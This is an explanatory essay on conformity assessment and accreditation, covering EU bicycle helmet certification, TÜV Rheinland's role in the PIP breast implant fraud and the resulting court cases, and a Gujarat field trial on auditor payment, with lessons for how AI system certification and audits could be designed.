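# What accreditation infrastructure credible AI system certification would require

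## How standards, testing, certification and accreditation fit together

Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. The CE mark on a toy and a factory's quality certificate are both based on it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of AI systems in its "high-risk" class to put them through a conformity assessment before selling them. The Act takes over an arrangement that Europe already uses for toys, machinery and medical devices. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, describes how private organisations verify conformity under this arrangement, while a single public authority in each country assesses and monitors those organisations.

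Standards bodies write the requirements an object must meet and usually the methods for checking them. Laboratories test the object by measuring its characteristics with a set procedure. Certifiers weigh the test results and other evidence and decide whether to issue a certificate, which is a third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements. Accreditation bodies assess the laboratories and certifiers, and attest that each is competent and impartial for a defined scope of work, which might include bicycle helmets but not gas masks. A scheme is the set of rules for one kind of certificate, covering what to assess, against which standard, by which methods and how often.

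The work is divided mostly because of conflicts of interest. A manufacturer that wrote its own requirements could write ones its product already meets. A laboratory that earned more from a pass than from a fail would have a motive to interpret measurements favourably. Certifiers sell certificates, and each refusal displeases a paying customer, so a body that doesn't sell them has to check the certifiers' work. Running a drop rig also takes different skills from judging whether another organisation is fit to run one.

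In practice, these roles are not fully separate. One company often owns both the laboratory and the certification body, and certifiers help write the standards they later apply. The rules are strictest about keeping assessors independent of the organisation they assess.

Practitioners classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the product's maker and buyer. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product and declares the result. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks the product or hires someone to do so, as when a retail chain tests sample helmets before placing an order. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both maker and buyer. Product certification is by definition third-party work under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers (ISO, *Conformity assessment*, 2012). A product can go through more than one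 kind of assessment before it goes on sale.

### A bicycle helmet sold in Europe

The law comes first. *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets essential health and safety requirements for personal protective equipment, most of them in general terms. For example, equipment must give "adequate protection" against the risks it is meant for. Laboratories can't test for that until someone defines it in measurable terms.

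The requirements for cycling helmets are in CEN's *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012), usually known as EN 1078. CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, whose members are the national standards bodies. Its technical committee on head protection drafts the text and the members vote on it. EN 1078 covers construction, field of vision, shock absorption, straps and labelling. For example, the chin strap must be at least 15 mm wide, may stretch by no more than 35 mm under a sudden load, and must have a buckle that opens with one hand while the load is still on.

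The committee draws on accident data, published research and expert judgement. Sales of the text recover some of the cost. DIN, the German standards body, lists *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), a draft of the next edition, from 105.20 euros.

Following EN 1078 is voluntary. The European Commission's *Personal protective equipment (PPE)* explains that a manufacturer can meet the regulation directly or through harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. EN 1078 has had that status under the regulation since March 2018, so a helmet that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another technical solution has to convince the certifier that it meets those requirements, which is usually more work.

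How much outside checking follows depends on the risk category. Category I covers minimal risks, such as sunlight in the eyes, and the maker does its own assessment. Category III is a closed list of hazards that can kill or do irreversible damage, including drowning, electric shock and falls from a height. Category II covers everything else, including most helmets, according to *PPE helmet testing*, a guide from the testing company SGS. Although a bicycle crash can kill, blows to the head are not on the Category III list, which makes a difference later, at the factory.

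The maker of a Category II product applies to a notified body of its choice, a certifier that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under the law. The maker sends a technical file, sample helmets (four for each size under EN 1078) and a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. The notified body tests the samples in its own laboratory or hires another, and is responsible for the work either way. The maker pays for this through the certifier's fee.

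At the laboratory, technicians fit the helmet to an artificial head, drop it onto a flat anvil and onto one shaped like a kerbstone, and record the peak acceleration. They report the measurements, and someone else decides whether to certify the helmet.

Even a drop test leaves room for interpretation, though. The European Coordination of Notified Bodies (2024) keeps a list of agreed answers to questions of interpretation, including one on how to align the falling headform and another on the kerbstone anvil. The certifiers' working group approved the answer on alignment in April 2018, but the last of three committees did not endorse it until June 2023. In the meantime, two laboratories that aligned the headform differently could have got different results from identical helmets.

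The notified body decides whether the design passes by comparing the file and the measurements with the requirements. If it passes, the notified body issues an EU type-examination certificate, valid for at most five years. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate, give detailed reasons, and inform the national authority and the other notified bodies. BSI's *EU Type Examination Certificate* for the British maker Hedkayse attests only that BSI carried out the prescribed examination and that the helmet meets the relevant requirements of the regulation. The full evaluation report stays private unless the maker agrees to release it.

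Kubbinga's *EG-Konformitätserklärung* (2024), a declaration of conformity for an ordinary shop helmet made by Shunde Moon Helmet, is an example of the paperwork. TÜV Rheinland LGA Products, notified body number 0197, examined the type against EN 1078 and issued a certificate valid from 25 January 2022 to 24 January 2027.

That certificate covers a design and some specimens. For Category II, the manufacturer alone is responsible for making every later helmet match the approved one, and signs a declaration saying so. The regulation does not require any outsider to visit the factory. If head impact were on the Category III list, a notified body would have to test a sample of the production at least once a year or audit the factory's quality system. The CE mark on a bicycle helmet therefore rests on a third-party assessment of the design and a first-party assessment of each helmet produced, and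 a shopper cannot tell this from the mark. National market surveillance authorities can still investigate helmets on sale and order them withdrawn, at the taxpayer's expense. When the certificate expires, the notified body renews it without new tests if the helmet, the applicable standards and the state of the art have not changed.

The accreditation body assesses the certifier and never needs to see Shunde Moon's helmet. *Beleidsregel Accreditatie (RvA-BR001-NL)* (2025), from the Dutch accreditation body Raad voor Accreditatie, gives the clearest account of how this works. Accreditation there runs in four-year cycles, normally with an assessment every year. Assessors read the certifier's records, interview its staff, and watch them at work or check the work afterwards. The assessors choose which activities to look at, because a certifier allowed to choose would show its best people. The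 certifier pays for the assessment. It pays more and waits longer if it wants accreditation for an activity the Dutch body has never accredited, because the accreditor must first work out what to require.

The government designates notified bodies in a separate step. The helmet regulation does not require a certifier to have an accreditation certificate for this, but having one shortens the period in which the Commission and the other member states can object to two weeks, compared with two months for a certifier that relies on other evidence. Notified bodies for AI need a separate designation under the AI Act.

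### The standards for the assessors

Laboratories, certifiers and accreditors must also meet standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish these as the ISO/IEC 17000 series, in which ISO/IEC 17000 defines the vocabulary. The counts below come from *Who we are* (2026) by the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies.

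| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they produce | Accreditations under the EA agreement, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measurements | 16,674 testing, 3,352 calibration |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Findings about a particular item, such as a lift or a boiler | 6,591 |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certificates for the way an organisation runs itself | 1,258 |
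| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certificates for the thing itself | 2,154 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Certificates of an individual's competence | 856 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Accreditation of all the bodies above | 44 accreditation bodies have signed the agreement |

Testing accreditations outnumber product certification accreditations by almost eight to one. Most measurements never lead to a certificate, and one certifier can use many laboratories. An organisation that does several of these jobs needs an accreditation for each, because competence at testing helmets doesn't show that it can audit a factory.

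ISO published revised editions of two of the standards, 17020 and 17024, in the spring of 2026, as EA's *Publication of the new international standards* reports. Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new 17020, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from the British accreditor UKAS. The American accreditor IAS (2026) also gives certifiers of persons three years to move to the new 17024. The new 17024 has a section on artificial intelligence, but it covers certifiers' use of AI in their own certification process, for instance to monitor examinations, and does not set requirements for certifying AI systems.

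### What the standards demand on impartiality

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), in its introduction to ISO/IEC 17065, describes the value of certification as the confidence that an impartial and competent third party creates. JSM's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), guidance from Malaysia's standards department, reproduces the main rules that follow from this. A product certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain what it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. If a scheme includes evaluating the client's management system, the certifier also may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits.

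The ban on consultancy is the one that people most often encounter. It exists because an adviser who recommended a chin strap and later assessed it would be judging their own work. The ban covers every part of the same legal entity and any organisation under its control, so a certifier cannot avoid it by setting up a separate advice department. It also applies to individuals. Under the Malaysian guidance, the recognised safeguard is a gap of at least two years before someone who has advised a client may work on that client's certification.

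How far the ban goes depends on what counts as consultancy. ISO/IEC 17065 defines it narrowly as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product to be certified. EA (2024) said in a published answer that a certifier may offer advice in a completely different field, unrelated to the product. EA is stricter about research and development. Its *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) treats outsourced development for a manufacturer as "more than consultancy" and rules it out for products within the scope of accreditation. So a certifier can lawfully earn other fees from a company whose products it certifies, as long as its advice doesn't concern the certified product or, where the scheme covers it, the management system. Whether this keeps the certifier independent enough is open to doubt, particularly in a small field where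 the same few experts do all the advising and assessing.

The European Union's helmet regulation forbids notified bodies from tying the pay of top managers or assessors to the number of assessments carried out or their results. Assessors must be free of financial pressure that might sway their judgement. Certifiers must also continually look for threats to their impartiality. ANAB, an American accreditor, stresses that the duty in ISO/IEC 17065 to "identify" risks is distinct from any duty to respond to them.

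Inspection bodies follow looser rules, because some of them belong to the company whose equipment they inspect. ISO/IEC 17020 used to sort them into types A, B and C by degree of independence. The 2026 edition has only type A, which is fully independent, and "non-A". A report from a non-A body can be sound, but readers need to know that the body is not fully independent.

Europe's national accreditation bodies are non-profit, hold a mandate from their governments and do not compete with one another, so a certifier that dislikes its accreditor's decision cannot normally switch to another country's accreditor. The Dutch accreditor also refuses any certifier whose activities might compromise the accreditor's own objectivity, such as one that publicly vouches for other organisations' compliance with the accreditation standards. Accreditors have no such monopoly in the United States, where ANAB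 and IAS both accredit bodies that certify people.

### Certifying a product, a management system or a person

Three of the standards in the table govern certifiers. The certificates those certifiers issue can look similar but mean very different things.

A product certificate is a claim about the product itself. For example, TÜV Rheinland examined a type of helmet and found that it met EN 1078, so a buyer has some reason to think that a helmet of that type will absorb the kind of impact the standard specifies.

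A management system is an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for controlling its work. Suppose the same factory holds a certificate under ISO 9001, the common standard for quality management. This means an auditor has found that the factory sets quality objectives, keeps records, investigates complaints and corrects its mistakes. These practices make good helmets more likely, but the audit doesn't test the helmets themselves, and a well-run factory can consistently produce a poor design. Management system certificates are popular partly because one standard fits nearly any organisation, without requiring agreement on how to test its products.

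A certificate for a person is a claim about competence, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A certified auditor has passed an examination and meets the scheme's other conditions for a particular job or role. The certificate does not cover the auditor's employer or anything the auditor later audits.

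Some schemes deliberately use evidence about an organisation to support a claim about a product. For Category III equipment, the helmet regulation lets a maker choose between yearly checks on sampled products and an audit of its factory's quality system. Relying on the audit can be reasonable, since an auditor who understands the production process may notice things that a handful of samples would not reveal. But the audit supports the claim about the product only if the organisation's procedures control the property that matters and its records are accurate.

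The distinction between certifying an organisation and certifying a product matters a great deal for AI, because management standards already exist but product standards are scarce. A company can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, even if its certifier has never tested a model. The certificate may be deserved, but it covers how the company manages AI, and a customer would be wrong to take it to mean that the company's chatbot is safe.

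### Five questions to put to any certificate

A standard may not cover what people care about. Cyclists care about brain injury, and in many crashes the head strikes at an angle and rotates, but the current edition of EN 1078 tests only direct blows. CEN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), the draft of the next edition, adds a test in which a helmeted headform hits a slanted anvil at 6.5 metres per second and may not rotate faster than 35 radians per second, or about five and a half revolutions per second. The draft's project page lists the formal vote as closing on 5 January 2027 and publication in March 2027, four years after the public draft. Until then, competent people can fully certify a helmet without any test of rotation.

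The draft bicycle helmet standard limits peak acceleration to 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration of gravity, when a helmet hits a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second, the speed reached in a fall of about one and a half metres. This is a sensible stand-in for a cyclist toppling onto the road, but a much weaker one for a collision with a car. The draft acknowledges this limit and calls for wearers to be told that no helmet can always prevent injury or death. It also requires samples to be heated, chilled and artificially aged, since a test done only at room temperature could pass a helmet that fails in heat or cold.

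Rules on salaries protect the individual assessor, but the certifying firm still depends on fees from the companies it assesses, and those companies choose it. This gives the firm a financial reason not to refuse certification. Jacobs and colleagues note that critics of the AI Act have made the same complaint about its private assessors. In the helmet trade, a few things counter this incentive. Other notified bodies learn of refusals, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to shop around after a failure, and a certifier that passes bad products risks losing its designation. How much these risks count against the loss of a large client is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a good deal with how many clients the certifier has.

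An accreditor can see how a certifier actually works by watching an assessor examine a helmet or reviewing a finished file, whereas manuals show only what the certifier intends to do. EA calls accreditation the "last level of control" in the chain, so problems the accreditor misses will usually go unnoticed until a product fails in use. Accreditors themselves undergo peer evaluation by teams from other countries' accreditation bodies.

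EU law requires national authorities to recognise accreditation bodies that have passed peer evaluation, and to accept certificates from the certifiers those bodies accredit. Outside the EU, acceptance depends on an agreement or on the goodwill of whoever receives the certificate. Britain kept the helmet rules when it left the EU, but its version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), requires the examiner to be an "approved body" under British law. Shunde Moon's helmet therefore has two certificates. TÜV Rheinland issued the EU certificate in January 2022, and Intertek issued the British one ten months later, against the same edition of the same standard.

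## The PIP breast implants and their certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants filled with a cheap silicone gel it made itself, instead of the medical gel named in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, the German company that also examined Shunde Moon's helmet, was PIP's notified body from 1997 until the fraud became public in 2010.

PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses la responsabilité du certificateur allemand confirmée*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. The newspaper puts the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than half later had them removed. By 2015 the French health authorities had counted 7,500 women with problems such as malfunction, leaking gel, infection or inflammation.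 On the available evidence, the gel does not seem to have been poisonous. British tests in 2012, which *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants* summarises, found high levels of certain siloxanes but no toxic effect on cells or DNA.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked

The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices let makers of high-risk devices choose between several procedures. PIP used "full quality assurance", in which a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the design on paper, and then makes periodic surveillance visits. Assurance about the product therefore depended mostly on certification of the organisation that made it.

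*Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), a ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the dates. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007. French criminal investigators later found that PIP had begun using the unapproved gel in October 2002, the month of the first renewal. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, its highest risk class, so a notified body also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified it nineteen days later. The file named a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but PIP bought none of it that year.

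TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Le Quotidien du Médecin counts thirteen visits between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which turned up a breach of the rules. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant. In *PIP-Brustimplantate* (2023), it argues that it certified the quality system, as EU law prescribed, and that PIP deceived it along with everyone else.

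The deception depended on the advance notice. Before each announced audit, PIP switched its production line back to the approved gel and hid every trace of the unapproved one, as the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, recounts in its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020). PIP also deleted its purchases of unapproved materials from its computerised purchasing records, but left the entries for the approved NuSil gel unchanged. Those entries showed purchases falling sharply from 2002 and stopping in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified model. Anyone who compared the purchases with the production figures would have had to ask what was in the implants.

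Doctors began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, but TÜV Rheinland's lawyers later argued that the cumulative rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. They also said the law did not require incident reports to be sent to notified bodies. If so, the organisation responsible for keeping the certificate under review had no regular way of learning how the implants performed in patients.

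The French medical products regulator found the gel when it inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and TÜV Rheinland suspended and then withdrew its certificates. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013, partly for defrauding TÜV Rheinland, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2016.

### When a notified body has to look harder

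After PIP collapsed, injured women looked for someone else to sue, and the certifier was still solvent. PIP's insurer, Allianz, had limited its cover to harm suffered in French territory. The EU Court of Justice held in June 2020 that this limit was not indirect discrimination by nationality, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. The Bundesgerichtshof then asked the EU Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body, and whether that body's role was to protect patients.

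In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But it had to be alert, and if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to establish whether the certificate could stand. The Court accepted that certifiers need some discretion, but reasoned that their obligations would mean nothing if they could ignore such evidence. It also held that the notified body was involved to protect the people who receive the device. Whether those people could claim damages from a negligent certifier depended on national law.

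This is a reasonable reading of the directive, but it leaves a gap. A certifier has to look harder only when there is evidence of a problem, and one that examines very little will rarely find any. Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty over whether notified bodies still needed to make unannounced inspections, which the European Commission had urged them to do since 2013.

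### France and Germany reach different results

Early claims failed in Germany, where the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. In February 2020 the court ruled on a health insurer's suit seeking about €50,000 for repeat operations on 26 women. It held that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get its products onto the market, not to protect patients. But it also held that the law on notified bodies exists partly to protect patients, so a certifier that breaks it can in principle be liable in tort. The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg.

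TÜV Rheinland reports that the last suit then pending in Germany ended in its favour in 2023, after more than 240 earlier dismissals, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims. It concludes that German courts at every level agreed that it had acted responsibly. But at least one court, in Nuremberg, did not decide that question. It dismissed the insurer's claim on purely legal grounds and said that it therefore did not matter whether TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties.

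In November 2013, a French commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable and awarded about 1,700 women provisional payments of €3,000 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in July 2015. *Prothèses PIP le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause*, also in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that the women technically had to repay the money as a result. The Cour de cassation annulled the appeal judgment in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had failed to ask whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch between gel and implants.

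Other women had meanwhile won a second round of cases in Toulon, and this time the appeal court in Aix upheld the judgments. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) describes the February 2021 ruling as the first by an appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable over PIP. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed €3,000 for each, pending medical assessments. It did not admit the claims of another 6,205 whose documents did not establish that they had the certified model. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV Rheinland at fault, but only for part of the period.

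On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault final. TÜV Rheinland had argued that comparing purchases with output was a complex accounting exercise. An auditor would have to isolate one gel from many raw materials and one type of implant from the rest, then adjust for existing stocks, and nobody would do that without a reason for suspicion. The court rejected this argument because the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department. A year with no purchases of the only approved gel was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the other gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so such a visit would have exposed the fraud, and a call to NuSil would have been nearly as effective.

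The German and French courts applied the same European ruling to different accounts of what the auditors had done. In the facts it sent to Luxembourg, the German court stated that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected business records. On that account, the certifier had no warning and no general duty to look for one. The French judges worked from a criminal file, according to which the auditors had been in the purchasing department, where the warning was available to them. The French version seems better grounded because it comes from interviews with the auditors.

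The Cour de cassation left open who gets paid and for which years. It faulted the Aix court for holding TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a companion ruling, *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), it rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006 as too late, given the missing purchases of 2004. It sent these questions to the appeal court in Lyon. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* (2024). That is over €16,000 each on average. The company's lawyer recommended an appeal. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, list two more Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 in which the certifier's failure to make unannounced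 inspections could make it liable.

A certifier of medical devices can therefore be liable to patients in France, and in principle in Germany, though no PIP claimant is known to have won there. This liability is a slow and fairly small deterrent. The provisional payments confirmed in 2021 total about €40 million, for a company with annual revenue of around €2.3 billion, and they came more than a decade after the implants left the market.

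### Checking the checkers

Before the scandal, each member state designated and supervised its own notified bodies, and a manufacturer could hire a notified body in any member state. A lenient authority in one country could therefore expose patients in all the others to unsafe devices. The Commission also found that notified bodies interpreted the rules on audits differently.

In September 2013 the European Commission acted on both problems. An implementing regulation required national authorities to carry out joint assessments with assessors from the Commission and other member states when they designated a notified body for medical devices. In a separate, non-binding recommendation, the Commission asked notified bodies to visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years.

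The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made the system permanent and stricter. A certifier applies to its national authority, which reviews the application and reports to the Commission. The Commission then appoints a team, normally one of its own experts and two from other member states. The team reviews the documents and visits the certifier's offices with the national authority. The certifier must correct any shortcomings they find, and the team gives its opinion on the result. The member state still makes the final decision, but it must take account of a recommendation from a committee of all the national authorities. The joint reviews recur every few years, and the national authority checks the certifier annually.

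The same regulation changed how audits are done. Auditors must visit unannounced at least once every five years, less often than the Commission had recommended in 2013, and must test samples from production. A lead auditor may not normally stay with one manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. For Class III devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought match the quantities of devices made, a comparison that would have caught PIP.

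These changes to the audits probably matter more to a case like PIP than the joint assessments do. A team of foreign experts reviewing TÜV Rheinland's file on PIP in 2005 would have found announced visits and no product tests, both of which the directive allowed. A sharp assessor might have noticed the missing gel, but only by redoing the audit. Supervisors can hold a certifier to its rules, but in this case the rules required too little. The French finding of fault did not depend on PIP having chosen and paid its own auditor, an arrangement that the reform did not change.

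### Fewer certifiers and a queue

Stricter designation left fewer notified bodies. Roughly 80 worked under the old medical device directives in the early 2010s, and about 60 remained by 2017. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 had been through the new process, and the number didn't reach 50 until about 2025. Not all of the bodies that dropped out had done poor work. Some merged or decided that the new requirements weren't worth the expense, and Brexit removed the British ones.

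The notified bodies that remained had far more work. The regulation required more clinical evidence, covered products that had never needed a notified body, and required every device already on sale to be certified again. Certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission gave when it asked for more time. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

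Manufacturers and doctors warned that hospitals would run out of some devices. The risk was greatest for products with small markets, such as heart catheters for infants, because a new certificate can cost more than the product earns. A device withdrawn for this reason may have worked well for years, and the patients who go without it are harder to count than those with a ruptured implant. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for Class III devices and most other implants, and to the end of 2028 for the rest, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

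The extension kept products available but delayed the protection. A breast implant with a certificate from the old system can stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than seventeen years after inspectors visited PIP's factory. After the French rulings of May 2023, the medical journal Prescrire still expected the stronger powers notified bodies gained in 2017 to take several years to have an effect.

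Critics of the reform are right about the backlog, but avoiding it did not require weaker supervision. The checks that would have exposed PIP are cheap: an unannounced visit, a comparison of two columns of figures, a phone call to a supplier. Most of the backlog came from re-examining every existing product while the certifiers were themselves waiting for approval. The EU could have designated the certifiers first, then set manufacturers' deadlines according to how many were designated. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the regulation, including the rule that certificates expire after five years. Some of the same certifiers are also expected to assess medical AI.

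## An experiment on who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid its own certifier, as companies that need a certificate usually do. One fraud can't show how much this "auditee-pays" model distorts auditors' work in general. The best measurement comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

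Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certification for false reports. Even so, the regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while the visits, sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

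The legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% above it. When the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements unannounced, 19% of the readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit.

The likeliest explanation for the clustering below the limit is that auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything. Factories trying to spend as little as possible on filters would also aim just below the limit, but then the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Auditors, like TÜV Rheinland at PIP, arranged their visits in advance, so some factories may have run their filters only on audit days. That doesn't explain why the colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did.

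### What the trial changed

The experiment covered the 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same spot and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat but not when or where it would happen.

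In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged the results into one score, and a perfect match scored zero. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

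Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings in both groups, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between audit and repeat readings, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
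| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

The new rules removed most but not all of the false reporting. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once, and firms that did so reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

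About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The drop was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, therefore slightly overstates the result in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants". The size of the difference also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

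Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit.

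### What the trial can't settle

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't separate the effect of who pays from the effects of random assignment, repeat measurements or a higher fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work. Repeat measurements would do little if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient, and a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee couldn't afford to take the samples.

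Some results hint at the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at the factories under these rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, though this comparison is over time and was not randomised. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories under the old rules, where the client still paid them. A realistic chance of a second measurement may therefore improve accuracy considerably by itself.

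Gujarat was in some ways an easy place to make this work. Pollution is a physical quantity, and two teams using the same equipment a few days apart should get similar readings. AI tests are less repeatable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that small differences in a test's setup, the model version or even the timing of requests can change the results substantially. Companies sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation. A second team could check the first only if the company froze the model and the first team recorded exactly what it did. Even then, some audit questions, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, call for judgement, and another team's opinion on those is weaker evidence than a repeated measurement.

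A second AI auditor may also share the first one's blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyzes this problem for audits that AI systems help to carry out. If the faults missed by *n* auditors have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. If Gujarat's auditors and colleges had all used a meter that read low, they would have agreed with each other and been wrong. For AI, repeat tests are most useful when the second team uses different tools, including different models to score the answers.

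The trial also benefited from an ample supply of auditors. It involved 42 small audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. The firms did similar work, so one could replace another. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and the people repeating their readings might eventually start to collude.

### What happened next

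Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and neither the regulator nor the audit firm has any say. The factory pays again, but at a fixed price and to a firm it did not choose. J-PAL does not report whether audits have stayed accurate under this system.

India adopted national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025, which also assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises them because a government officer's findings override the auditor's and nobody has to publish the audit reports. It is too early to judge the results. In December 2026, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* was still advising businesses on how to prepare.

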